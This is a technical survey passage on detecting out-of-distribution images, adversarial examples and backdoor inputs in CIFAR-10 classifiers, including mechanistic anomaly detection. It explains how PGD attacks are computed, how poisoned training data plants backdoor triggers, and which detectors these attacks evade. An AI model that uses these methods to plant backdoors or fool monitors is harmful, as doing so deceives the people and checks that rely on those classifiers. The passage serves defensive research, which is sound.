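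Digital images meet that condition, but this helps little in practice. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers with 256 possible values each, so the number of possible images has 7,399 digits, while CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. The theorem also concerns what some learning method could achieve with such a network. Fang and colleagues present it as theoretical support for MSP, ODIN and energy, but it does not show that ordinary training on ten classes would find the right weights, which is the step that Li and colleagues dispute.

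The most encouraging result is for far-OOD data, where a minimum distance separates every foreign image from every familiar one. Fang and colleagues show that detection is learnable in this case under suitable conditions, and that a nearest-neighbour detector can achieve it. This works because, with enough training images, every familiar image has a close neighbour among them and no foreign image does. They place CIFAR-10 against handwritten digits in this group, and house numbers probably belong there too. For near-OOD data such as CIFAR-100, they expect that the two sources may overlap, and they leave open whether detection is learnable.

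Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider this body of theory too pessimistic, given that detection works reasonably well in practice. The negative results depend heavily on requiring one guaranteed rate that covers every case. When Garov and Chaudhuri allow the amount of data needed to differ from case to case, several of these results become positive. This does not produce a detector that works on everything, but it makes the far-OOD successes less surprising.

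### A proxy that often works

A score can be a good guide to something it doesn't directly measure. MSP measures uncertainty about labels, yet it usually separates SVHN from CIFAR-10 well. Li and colleagues accept that these methods sometimes get reasonable results on benchmarks, but they claim that nothing guarantees a connection between what the scores measure and whether an image comes from another distribution.

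How well a classifier's score shows that an image comes from another distribution depends partly on what the classifier was trained to distinguish. Detection is hard, for example, when the network was never trained to tell cats from dogs. The networks in Ahmed and Courville's tests were trained on nine classes, which may be why MSP stayed well above chance.

Broad pre-training extends this, and Li and colleagues grant that it generally helps. They tested 54 networks and found that those with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to detect foreign images better with MSP. Among the most accurate networks, the pre-training data mattered more. Detection was much better for those pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, the larger collection from which the foreign images came. The "unknown" classes were therefore not new to those networks, as with the pre-trained transformer described earlier.

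The argument is therefore right that a classifier's score cannot guarantee that an image comes from another distribution, but it understates how useful the score can be. The score can be good evidence of an image's origin where someone has checked that the two are correlated. That correlation may not hold in other settings, as MSP's failure on one of the X-ray tasks showed.

### Warning of errors instead

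Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a detector should reject the inputs that a particular classifier gets wrong, wherever they come from. They call these inputs out-of-model-scope. On this view, an image's origin is useful only as a sign that the classifier may get it wrong, so users may not need to know the origin itself.

Misclassified images are not necessarily out-of-distribution (OOD), since a classifier can mislabel an ordinary image and correctly label one that looks nothing like its training data. Guérin and colleagues brightened CIFAR-10 test images in steps, and a ResNet-34's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. Anyone with the labels can count the errors at each step, but there is no obvious step at which the images become OOD.

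They then asked how safe a perfect OOD detector would be, and simulated one by using the known origin of each image. They tested it with two network designs and 27 foreign datasets, nine of which contained new classes. Even with new classes, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors in most experiments, because it accepted every familiar image that the classifier got wrong. It missed more when the foreign images were altered versions of familiar ones.

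The 7% depends on how many images of each kind the tests contained. The figure could be far worse in practice, where fewer images are foreign. If a classifier is wrong about 5% of familiar images and one input in 100 is foreign, then 10,000 inputs include 100 foreign images and 495 misclassified familiar ones. A perfect OOD detector would catch only the 100 foreign images, which are 17% of the 595 errors.

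Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, make a similar case and note that the stated purpose of many OOD papers is to detect classifier failures. They recommend AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve. To compute it, one accepts the images one at a time, starting with the most trusted, records the error rate among those accepted so far, and averages these rates. If the classifier is right about the first two of four images, wrong about the third and right about the fourth, the rates are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, which average 0.146. Lower is better, and either a more accurate classifier or a better confidence score can lower the AURC.

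These are some of their results for CIFAR-10, multiplied by 1,000:

| Network and score | CIFAR-10 | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | With SVHN | With TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, MSP | 5.62 | 93.0 | 429 | 198 |
| Convolutional, maximum logit | 6.38 | 94.0 | 421 | 191 |
| Transformer, MSP | 0.95 | 9.77 | 404 | 208 |
| Transformer, Mahalanobis | 1.48 | 16.0 | 410 | 185 |

The columns are not comparable. The SVHN figures are high mainly because SVHN has so many images, all of which the classifier gets wrong. If the test used all 26,032 test digits, even a perfect score would give the convolutional network about 380.

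Within each column, MSP does best on ordinary and corrupted CIFAR-10 images. When the test includes images from other datasets, the scores from OOD research do better, except that MSP beats Mahalanobis distance on SVHN with the transformer. Jaeger and colleagues found much the same across their other datasets. OOD scores had an advantage mainly on very different images, such as house numbers, and no method they tested beat simple softmax scores across the whole range of failures. A detector chosen for its SVHN result could therefore be worse at catching a classifier's mistakes on ordinary images.

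Other papers have since adopted this aim. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to set a detector's threshold, counts a detector as good if it rejects wrong predictions and accepts right ones, whatever the source of the input. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which deals with camera-based aircraft landing, treats error detection as a refinement of OOD detection.

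Kozyra and Reinert (2026), in *TASTE*, look for something in between, a score that responds to a change in the data only if the change affects the model. The score combines the slope of the model's output f with the slope of the log density of the training data:

score = Δf(x) + ∇log p(x) · ∇f(x)

where Δf is the sum of f's second derivatives. Its average is zero on familiar data.

One of their examples has two inputs from a standard normal distribution, and the model has to predict x₂ − x₁. If the model has learned this exactly, Δf is 0 and the score is x₁ − x₂. When the data shift by 10 units in a direction that raises both inputs equally, the right answers do not change and the average score stays at 0. When a shift of the same size raises one input and lowers the other by the same amount, the average score moves by 14.1. The density of the training data drops equally in both cases, so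 a density-based detector cannot distinguish the harmless shift from the harmful one.

This score is less effective at detecting whether an image comes from another distribution. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, its AUROC averages 76.5% across five other datasets, including SVHN, compared with 85.2% for energy. This is expected because the score is designed to ignore harmless differences, while the test counts every image from the other datasets as a target, even if its differences are harmless.

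An image's origin still matters for safety. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) explains that engineers justify a system's safety only for stated operating conditions. Once a car built for European roads encounters Chinese traffic signs, the safety argument no longer applies, even if the car reads the first few signs correctly. The paper also describes errors within the stated conditions, such as misreading a sign that was in the training data but that the model failed to learn, so safety engineers need warning of these errors as well as of images from outside those conditions.

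### Why SVHN hides the difference

Every SVHN image comes from outside the CIFAR-10 distribution, and a CIFAR-10 classifier always mislabels it because none of the classifier's ten classes is a digit. Detecting images from another distribution and detecting classification errors therefore both require flagging all 26,032 SVHN test images. The two aims can differ only on the CIFAR-10 test images that the classifier gets wrong, about 500 of 10,000 if its accuracy is 95%.

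A perfect detector of origin would catch 26,032 of the 26,532 errors in this test, or 98.1%, and every image it flagged would be both from SVHN and an error. A perfect detector of errors would rank every SVHN image above the 9,500 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images, so its AUROC for origin would be at least 95%, wherever it ranked the 500 misclassified ones. An excellent score on SVHN could therefore come from detecting either origin or errors.

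The 500 misclassified photographs can even lower a useful detector's score. If the detector flags only those photographs and the house numbers, the SVHN test records a 5% false alarm rate, although every flag is a correct warning. This is why Jaeger and colleagues exclude misclassified images from familiar classes when they test with new classes.

Detecting that an image comes from another distribution is different from detecting that the classifier has mislabelled it. At the first step of the brightness test that Guérin and colleagues describe, the classifier still labels 80.4% of the brightened photographs correctly. A perfect detector of images from another distribution would flag all of these photographs, so about four in five of its warnings would be about images that the classifier had labelled correctly.

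## How do adversarial examples and backdoor inputs differ from unfamiliar images?

A house number reaches a CIFAR-10 classifier by accident, while an attacker prepares adversarial examples and backdoor inputs on purpose. Expecting a detector with a good SVHN score to catch attacks too relies on the fifth assumption listed earlier, that success with unfamiliar images carries over to other abnormal inputs. In all three cases the classifier gives a wrong answer without warning, but the inputs differ in most of the other ways that a detector could use.

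| | House number | Adversarial example | Backdoor input |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it arises | It comes from another source, unaltered | An attacker computes a small change for this one image | An attacker adds a trigger that the poisoned training data contained |
| Correct label among the ten classes | None | The original one | The original one |
| Pixel distance from a natural CIFAR-10 image | Large | Small | Usually small |
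| Similar images in the training data | None | The photographs, without the alteration | Yes, with the attacker's label |
| What the classifier does | Picks some class, often with reduced confidence | Picks a wrong class, sometimes very confidently | Picks the attacker's class almost every time |

A CIFAR-10 classifier has a correct label for an adversarially altered image of a cat, and for an image of an airplane with a one-pixel backdoor trigger, because the cat and the airplane are still there. It has no correct label for a house number, so the only correct response is to reject the image.

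If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and an attack may change each of an image's 3,072 values by at most 8/255, a common limit, the attacked image is at most 1.74 from the original. A trigger that turns a single black pixel white moves the image by 1.73. Using the variances given earlier, and treating the average images of the two datasets as equal, a house number is typically about 18.6 from a random CIFAR-10 photograph. Two random CIFAR-10 photographs are about 19.5 apart, so raw distance doesn't distinguish the house numbers from the photographs. Attacked images are even harder to detect this way because each is so close to a natural photograph. To separate any of these inputs, a detector has to use the network's features or outputs.

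A backdoor input is familiar relative to the poisoned training data but not relative to clean data. A detector that measures distance to the nearest training images may accept the input because it is close to the attacker's poisoned examples. A detector has a better chance of flagging it by comparing it with a trusted set, a small collection of inputs on which the model is known to behave normally. This problem doesn't arise in the SVHN test, because house numbers are missing from the training data and would be missing from a trusted set too.

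### How an attacker makes an adversarial example

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a standard method. It starts from a photograph x with correct label y and a limit ε on how far any pixel value may change. At each step it works out how the classifier's loss would respond to a small change in every pixel value, moves each value by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls back any value that has gone past the limit:

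xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ loss(xₜ, y)))

A pixel might have a value of 100 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, with a limit of 8 on the total change and a step size of 2. If the gradient keeps pointing upwards, the value rises to 102, 104, 106 and then 108, where it stays. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes only one such step.

Such small changes can overturn a decision because their effects add up across many pixel values. Suppose, for illustration, that the gap between two logits changes by an average of 0.1 per unit change in each pixel value. Moving all 3,072 values by 8/255 in the right directions then changes the gap by about 9.6, far more than the 2.7 between dog and cat in the earlier temperature-scaling example.

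Other attacks, such as DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack (CW), search for the smallest change that alters the label. Such a change moves the image only just across the boundary between two classes, where both have nearly equal probabilities, so a detector based on MSP may flag it. PGD can keep changing the image until the wrong class has almost all the probability, and the detector then scores the image as very familiar.

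### One formula for two jobs

Lee and colleagues designed their 2018 detector, which uses the Mahalanobis distance described earlier, to flag both unfamiliar images and adversarial examples. They knew of no earlier method that worked well on both. With a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and a threshold that accepted 95% of normal images, their detector flagged 95.8% of CW adversarial examples, compared with 82.9% for the best earlier detector. That earlier detector estimates the local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) of the features, which is roughly the number of directions in which the data spread out around a point. LID tends to be higher around adversarial examples.

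The same formula also flagged 96.4% of house numbers, but the detector was fitted differently for each result, because Lee and colleagues learned the layer weights from examples of the inputs to be detected. The useful layers can differ between kinds of input. For DeepFool examples, early layers often worked better than the final features. A system in use would need a single set of weights for all the inputs it might receive.

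Lee and colleagues partly answer this objection. They fitted a version of their detector to FGSM examples only and report that it also detects DeepFool, CW and an iterated form of FGSM. Settings chosen on adversarial examples also worked fairly well on SVHN. Neither result shows that a detector fitted to SVHN, or to no abnormal inputs, would detect attacks.

Kozyra and Reinert tested this more directly. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and ran ten detectors without training the classifier on any abnormal images. The adversarial examples came from FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack, which runs several strong attacks. The foreign images came from SVHN and four other datasets. These are average AUROCs for six of the detectors. ReAct limits unusually large activations before computing a score, and TASTE is Kozyra and Reinert's own score, described earlier.

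| Detector | Foreign images | Adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 85.2% | 35.5% |
| k-th nearest neighbour | 82.9% | 46.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 81.9% | 58.2% |
| MSP | 80.3% | 35.8% |
| TASTE | 76.5% | 61.4% |
| ReAct | 70.8% | 59.8% |

Of the ten detectors, Energy is the best on unfamiliar images and the second worst on adversarial examples. The rank correlation between the detectors' results on the two tasks is −0.30. With so few detectors, that is hard to distinguish from zero, but it gives no evidence that better OOD detectors are also better at detecting adversarial examples.

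MSP and energy did worse than guessing at detecting adversarial examples, because the classifier was usually more confident about them than about ordinary photographs. Flagging the images with the highest confidence instead would give an AUROC of about 64%, but that rule would fail on SVHN's house numbers.

The classifier was fine-tuned for only five passes, and its scores on foreign images are lower than those in many other papers, so the exact figures may not carry over to a better network. However, the gap between the columns is too wide for the limited training to explain. Mahalanobis distance also does far worse here than in Lee and colleagues' experiment, probably because they fitted weights to the attacks and because CW looks for a minimal change. Kozyra and Reinert found the opposite failure on ImageNet, where SCOPED, a detector built on a generative model, had the best AUROC on adversarial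 examples, at 78.7%, but scored 47.9% on foreign images.

### Making an unfamiliar image look familiar

An attacker can also start from a house number. The classifier already mislabels it, so the attacker alters it to raise the classifier's confidence until the detector accepts the image. A detector that is excellent on ordinary house numbers can therefore be useless on altered ones.

Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, measured how much small changes to an unfamiliar image can raise a classifier's confidence, and tried to guarantee a limit on that confidence. In one of their examples, a classifier trained with outlier exposure correctly had low confidence on a photograph of a chimpanzee, which is not a CIFAR-10 class. The classifier became overconfident when they changed each pixel value by at most 0.01 on a scale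 from 0 to 1, a difference people can hardly see.

An attack can only show that a detector fails. If the attack finds nothing, a stronger one might still succeed. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore used interval bound propagation, which follows a whole range of possible inputs through the network at once. Suppose a unit computes 2a − b, where a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3. Its output must lie between 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5 and 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1. Repeating this for every unit in every layer gives an upper limit on the gap between any two logits. If no logit can exceed another by more than 0.5 anywhere in the allowed range, the top probability for ten classes cannot exceed

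1 / (1 + 9e^(−0.5)) ≈ 15.5%

The limits are valid but can be wider than necessary, because the calculation assumes the inputs to each unit can all take their worst values at once.

Their training method, GOOD, lowers this upper limit on a large collection of outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images. It can apply the worst-case penalty to all outliers or only to the easiest ones in each batch. They compared it with ordinary training, with outlier exposure, and with ACET, which trains on outliers that an attack has altered. These are the results for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. The last three columns are AUROCs.

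| Training | Classification accuracy | Ordinary SVHN | SVHN under attack | Guaranteed minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.1% | 87.7% | 10.6% | 0% |
| Outlier exposure | 90.7% | 97.6% | 3.7% | 0% |
| ACET | 89.3% | 96.6% | 88.0% | 0% |
| GOOD, easiest 40% of outliers | 89.5% | 95.4% | 38.0% | 24.9% |
| GOOD, all outliers | 90.1% | 75.5% | 58.9% | 56.9% |

The true worst case lies roughly between the last two columns, since the attack may miss the most damaging change and the guarantee may be too cautious. The range is approximate because the attack covered only 1,000 images, while the guarantee was computed for the full test set. Outlier exposure has the best score on unaltered house numbers, but its true worst case is about 4% or less. For ACET, the worst case could be anything up to 88%. For GOOD with all outliers, it is about 57% to 59%, which is a precise estimate but not much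 better than guessing.

Classification accuracy hardly drops, but on ordinary detection GOOD with all outliers scores 12 points below a classifier with no special training. Bitterwolf and colleagues attribute this to the outliers, some of which still show animals and vehicles from the CIFAR-10 classes. If the network must have low confidence on those images, it will also have low confidence on many CIFAR-10 images.

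GOOD did much better in the reverse test, where SVHN supplied the familiar images. It guaranteed an AUROC of 98.1% on CIFAR-10 photographs, even though the allowed change was three times as large, and the network still classified 96.3% of digits correctly. Certified detection is evidently practical for some pairs of datasets, but in 2020 it was not practical with CIFAR-10 as the familiar dataset and SVHN as the unfamiliar one.

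### How poisoned data plants a backdoor

A backdoor attack begins before training. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, divide the training set into a benign part and a poisoned part, in which every image contains the trigger pattern. In a corrupted-label attack the attacker also chooses the labels of the poisoned images, whereas in a clean-label attack the legitimate trainer labels them. Training minimises the usual loss over both parts, so the network learns the ordinary task from the benign images and the attacker's rule from the poisoned ones.

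Guo and colleagues judge a backdoor attack by two measures. The network's accuracy on clean test images should stay about the same as a benign network's, so that nobody notices the attack. The attack success rate, the share of test images containing the trigger that the network assigns to the attacker's class, should be high.

A small share of poisoned training images can be enough to create a backdoor. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, added 250 mislabelled images with a small mark to the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images (0.5%). The mark could be a single pixel that looks like dirt on a car. In many of their runs, the network then assigned more than 90% of marked test images to the attacker's chosen class, while its accuracy on clean images stayed between 92% and 93%.

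Someone who checks the network on clean data will therefore find nothing wrong. But the poisoned images remain in the training set, and two methods from 2018 look for them there. Neither needs a trusted set of images. Both examine all the images with a given label together, whereas the detectors in the SVHN test score one new image at a time.

### Activation clustering

A stop sign with a sticker on it, mislabelled "speed limit", gets the same answer from a poisoned network as a real speed-limit sign does, but for different reasons. The network recognises a stop sign and the sticker. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, reasoned that this difference should be visible in the network's activations. Their method has four steps:

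1. Train the network on the untrusted data, and record the activations of its last hidden layer for every training image.
2. Group the images by class, and reduce each group's activations to about ten numbers per image with independent component analysis, a method that looks for statistically independent patterns.
3. Split each class into two clusters with two-means clustering. This method places two centres, assigns every point to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until nothing changes.
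4. Decide whether either cluster is poisoned.

The last step is necessary because two-means clustering always returns two clusters, even for a clean class. Chen and colleagues got the best results by training a new network without the suspicious cluster and seeing how it classified the images left out. In a test with handwritten digits, some of the images labelled "0" were really 9s with a trigger. The new network classified 90% of the suspicious cluster as 9s and 1% as 0s. When the class was clean, the new network classified 96% of the left-out cluster under its original label.

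Checks that needed less computation were less reliable. If 15% of a class is poisoned, the poisoned cluster should contain about 15% of the class, but clean classes sometimes split as unevenly as 70% to 30%. A standard measure of how well two clusters fit the data gave the same value for one class of traffic signs whether or not it was poisoned.

With 10% of each digit class poisoned, the clusters separated poisoned from clean images with 99.97% accuracy. Clustering the raw pixels achieved only 58.6%, so the method depends on what the network has learned. The separation was perfect on photographs of traffic signs and on film reviews. The method also worked when Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into a single class, which might have split by digit instead.

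These results are strong for the cases tested, but all the triggers were conspicuous: a pattern in the corner of a digit, something like a sticky note on a stop sign, and the signature "travelerthehorse" at the end of a review. Chen and colleagues also did not use CIFAR-10.

### Spectral signatures

Tran and colleagues look for one direction in the feature space along which the images of a class vary most. For the images with a given label, let hᵢ be the features of image i and h̄ their average. The method subtracts the average from every hᵢ, stacks the results into a matrix, and computes its top singular vector v, which is the direction of greatest variation. Each image then gets the score

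outlier score = ((hᵢ − h̄) · v)²

Suppose the features of clean images have a variance of 1 in every direction, and 5% of the images in the class are poisoned, with an average 11 units from the clean average. The poisoned images add 0.05 × 0.95 × 11² ≈ 5.7 to the variance along the line between the two averages, for a total of 6.7. The variance in other directions stays at 1, so v points along that line. The average of the whole class is 0.55 from the clean average and 10.45 from the poisoned one, so clean images score about 1.3 on average and poisoned images about 110.

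Tran and colleagues prove that the method can separate the two groups if the squared distance between their centres is at least 6σ²/ε, where σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction and ε is the poisoned share. The distance that guarantees separation rises from about 11σ when the poisoned share is 5% to 24.5σ when it is 1%. The method may also succeed at smaller distances, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

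The method removes the highest-scoring images from every class, because the defender doesn't know which class the attacker chose, and then trains the network again. From each class it removes 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned images expected. If that number is 250, it discards 375 images from each of the ten classes, or 3,750 in total, to remove 250 poisoned ones. Accuracy after retraining was again between 92% and 93%, so discarding the extra images did no visible harm.

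Tran and colleagues list 18 attacks on a ResNet that used 250 poisoned images each. In 12 of them, the backdoor worked on more than 90% of marked test images, and the method never left more than one poisoned image behind. In the other six, the backdoor was weaker, and the method left between 1 and 57. It left 57 in the weakest attack, which worked on 74.2% of marked images. This makes sense because the method depends on the network having strengthened the trigger's signal in its features, and that signal is fainter when the backdoor is only partly learned. Retraining still reduced that attack's success rate to 2.0%, compared with 1.2% for a network trained without poisoned images.

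### Triggers that leave little trace in the features

Both methods rely on the network representing poisoned images differently from the rest of their class. Feature-based OOD detectors rely on a similar difference between house numbers and CIFAR-10 images, so it is natural to try them on triggered images.

Fu, Veldanda and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Backdoors in Neural Networks Using Novel Feature-Based Anomaly Detection*, did this with a trusted set of clean images, 5,000 of them for CIFAR-10. Their own novelty detector reduces an image's features to three measures of overall size and applies the local outlier factor, the comparison of densities described earlier. They also ran the Mahalanobis detector of Lee and colleagues. These are the shares of triggered images that each detector missed:

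| Model and trigger | Novelty detector | Mahalanobis detector |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, box and circle | 0.1% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, triangle and square | 0.2% | 0% |
| Handwritten digits, pixel pattern | 100% | 8.4% |
| Traffic signs, white box | 99.9% | Failed |
| Traffic signs, colour filter | 98.1% | Failed |

On CIFAR-10, an OOD detector caught every triggered image but also wrongly flagged about 14% of clean ones. The novelty detector flagged almost no clean images, so comparing the two detectors across columns is not fair. Comparing the rows is more informative. The novelty detector was nearly perfect on CIFAR-10 but missed almost every white box on a traffic sign, although people can see the box easily. How visible a trigger is to people is a poor guide to how much it changes the features that a particular detector measures.

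As a second check, Fu and colleagues trained new final layers on the trusted images and flagged any input for which the new and old layers gave different answers. On CIFAR-10 this missed about 94% of triggered images, but only 3.8% of the white boxes. Flagging an image when it fails either check therefore covers most cases. But the combination still missed 78.9% of images with the colour filter, which changes the whole picture a little and has no definite place or shape.

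### Adversarial detectors applied to triggers

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Detecting Malicious Examples of DNN Models*, adapted four methods for detecting adversarial examples to backdoors. They distinguish the two attacks by how far each moves an image past the boundary between classes. An attacker who wants the smallest possible change to one image will stop just past the boundary. A backdoor trigger usually moves the image much further because it has to work on every image.

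A method called model mutation adds random noise to the network's weights a hundred times and counts how often the answer for an input changes. With a little noise, answers for normal images stay the same and answers for adversarial examples change. With much more noise, answers for normal images change too, but answers for images with a backdoor trigger mostly stay the same. Because adversarial examples are less stable than normal images and triggered images are more stable, no single threshold on stability can flag both, so Jin and colleagues test each input twice.

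Another of the four methods, kernel density estimation, is closer to the OOD detectors in this report. It measures how densely the training images of the predicted class surround the input in feature space and flags inputs in thinly populated regions. Here are the AUROCs for these two methods, with CW as the adversarial attack:

| Model and trigger | Density, adversarial | Density, triggered | Mutation, adversarial | Mutation, triggered |
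|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, white square | 85.5% | 99.99% | 97.6% | 92.7% |
| Traffic signs, white square | 79.5% | 99.3% | 93.9% | 81.8% |
| Faces, square | 80.8% | 99.6% | 92.5% | 96.5% |
| Faces, trigger spread over the image | 78.0% | 70.9% | 84.9% | 80.8% |

Jin and colleagues conclude that the methods detect backdoors more accurately than the adversarial examples they were designed for. They do so in 10 of the 16 comparisons, with one tie. Most of the exceptions involve model mutation or the trigger spread over the whole face. With that trigger, density estimation drops from almost perfect to mediocre, and LID drops to 75.9%, from 87.7% with the square trigger.

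Some adversarial detectors did not transfer to backdoor inputs at all. Several of these detectors smooth the image, reduce its colours or add random noise, then check whether the network's answer changes. This works on adversarial images because their changes are easily disrupted, but a backdoor trigger usually survives, and the network still gives the attacker's answer. Jin and colleagues did not include images from other datasets, but the clustering experiment described in the next section compares all three kinds of input in one model.

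### Do adversarial examples use the backdoor?

If adversarial noise and triggers acted on the same machinery inside a network, one detector might reasonably catch both. Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, investigated this in poisoned transformers, most of them trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or TinyImageNet. They began by locating the trigger's effect. For many images they took the network's activations with the trigger, subtracted the activations without it, and averaged the differences:

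r = average of (activations with trigger − activations without)

They then altered the weights so that no layer could produce output along this direction. In 12 CIFAR-10 models, the attack's average success rate fell from 97.6% to 0.3%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 95.4% to 93.9%. Nearly all of the backdoor's effect in these models therefore depends on a single direction. The change did not always work as well on CIFAR-100, where the backdoor still worked when the trigger was a picture blended faintly into the whole image.

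Next they ran PGD on clean images and compared the resulting change in activations with r, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. For two stealthy triggers, one that warps the image slightly and one that reduces its range of colours, the activations of adversarial examples that ended up in the attacker's class moved noticeably along r in the middle layers. For most other triggers they did not. PGD usually did not push images into the attacker's class. On CIFAR-100, it did so for 0.2% of images in the models with the blended-picture trigger and for up to 4.1% in those with the warping trigger. An even spread over the classes would give about 1%.

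Karayalçin and colleagues suggest that PGD can exploit a stealthy trigger because both make changes too small to see. A visible patch is a larger change than PGD is allowed to make. The two attacks therefore use the same mechanisms in some models, depending largely on the trigger.

The overlap was clearer when they started from triggered images. PGD then moved the activations against r in the later layers, often with a similarity below −0.5, and returned about 20% to 50% of the images to their original class. Earlier work had found that PGD needs more steps to change the label of a triggered image than that of a clean one. Having to undo the backdoor first would explain the extra steps, and this explanation agrees with Jin and colleagues' view that triggered images lie far from the boundary.

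The analysis requires knowing the trigger, so it is not a defence. Karayalçin and colleagues also note that many backdoor defences that work well on convolutional networks are much weaker on transformers. The image experiments with activation clustering and spectral signatures all used convolutional networks.

### Are adversarial examples out-of-distribution?

Researchers disagree about whether to call adversarial examples OOD. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues called them a hard case of OOD, Lee and colleagues group them with OOD inputs as "abnormal samples", and Kozyra and Reinert include them in an OOD benchmark. The argument for counting them as OOD is that natural photographs practically never contain noise computed from a classifier's gradients, so attacked images follow a different distribution. Under the loose definition that Liang and colleagues use, which requires only that two distributions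 differ, attacked images are OOD, but so are slightly brightened photographs.

By contrast, Bitterwolf and colleagues describe OOD inputs as ones that "clearly do not belong to any class". An adversarial image of a cat still belongs to the cat class, so it would not be OOD under this description. Researchers who want detectors to flag only new classes would also have to exclude it, and would treat the misclassification as a failure of the classifier rather than a sign that the image is OOD.

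Karayalçin and colleagues summarise a view that adversarial examples exploit superficial correlations in the training data. For example, a faint texture may be more common in pictures of frogs, and a classifier that has learned to use it will call a cat a frog once the texture is strong enough. On this view, the pattern that misleads the network is one it learned from ordinary images. A backdoor trigger is then a special case in which an attacker deliberately put the correlation into the data.

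This account would also help explain why so many adversarial examples score as more familiar than real photographs on MSP and energy. It doesn't rule out detection. An image can combine familiar patterns in a way that no natural image does, and Lee and colleagues' fitted detector caught nearly all CW examples.

What these inputs are called matters little when choosing a detector. Guérin and colleagues hold that a monitor should reject whatever the classifier gets wrong, which makes successful attacks and house numbers equally good reasons for an alarm. But calling them all OOD can mislead if it suggests that a test on one kind can replace a test on another. In Bitterwolf and colleagues' experiment, the classifier trained with outlier exposure had an AUROC of 97.6% on house numbers, but 3.7% on the same kind of image after changes that people can hardly see.

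## What happens when all three kinds of input are clustered together?

A detection score measures how well a detector flags each kind of abnormal input, but it doesn't show whether those inputs resemble one another inside the network. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) ran house numbers, adversarial examples, backdoor inputs and ordinary photographs through one CIFAR-10 classifier and mapped how similarly it processed them. The house numbers formed groups separate from the ordinary photographs and from both kinds of attack.

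### Unusual reasons for an ordinary answer

The experiment belongs to a line of work called mechanistic anomaly detection, which Christiano and Xu set out in 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research organisation. They imagine a diamond in a vault, cameras pointed at it, and a model that predicts what the cameras will show. The model may make the same prediction, that the diamond will still appear on camera, either because the diamond will still be there or because a thief will tamper with the cameras. A mechanistic anomaly detector starts from cases where the model gave its answer for the normal reason, and flags new cases where the reason is different.

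ARC distinguishes detecting mechanistic anomalies from looking for strange inputs, because a model can process a strange input normally and an ordinary-looking one abnormally. If a CIFAR-10 classifier labels a house number as a ship because of the same straight edges it uses to recognise real ships, the image is out of distribution but is not a mechanistic anomaly. A picture of a cat with a one-pixel trigger looks ordinary, but the trigger makes the model process it abnormally.

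Backdoors make a convenient test because the experimenter knows which inputs use the extra mechanism. ARC also warns that such a detector could flag too much. If none of the reference cases include an attempt to steal the diamond, the detector might flag a clever new defence against a thief as readily as tampering with the cameras.

### Comparing images by how their losses move

Most of the detectors described so far use a network's outputs or activations. Lyons Keenan and colleagues instead change the weights slightly, many times over, and watch what happens to the loss on each image. If two images depend on the same parts of the network, the same changes should hurt both. The method has six steps:

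1. Run every image through the trained network and record the class it predicts. This prediction serves as the image's label from then on, because nobody knows the correct label of a new input. A triggered cat that the network calls an airplane gets the label "airplane".
2. Move all the weights a tiny distance, partly at random.
3. Compute the loss on every image with the new weights, treating its recorded label as correct.
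4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, typically 2,000 times. The list of losses for one image is its loss trace.
5. Compute the correlation between every pair of traces, and subtract it from 1 to get a distance.
6. Draw the images as points on a flat map with UMAP, a program that tries to put each point close to its nearest neighbours.

Each move of the weights follows the formula

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − (ε/2) · [(nβ/m) · ∇L(wₜ) + γ · (wₜ − w*)] + √ε · ηₜ

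where w* stands for the trained weights, L is the loss added up over a random batch of m images from a set of n clean ones, and ηₜ is random noise. The term with ∇L keeps the network good at classifying clean images, and the term with γ pulls the weights back towards their trained values. For the image backdoors, Lyons Keenan and colleagues set γ to 10,000. That pull alone would typically keep each weight within about 0.01 (1/√γ) of its trained value, so the method examines this particular network and its close neighbours.

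An invented example with four steps shows how the comparison works. The network calls all three of these images airplanes.

| Step | Trusted airplane | New airplane | Triggered cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

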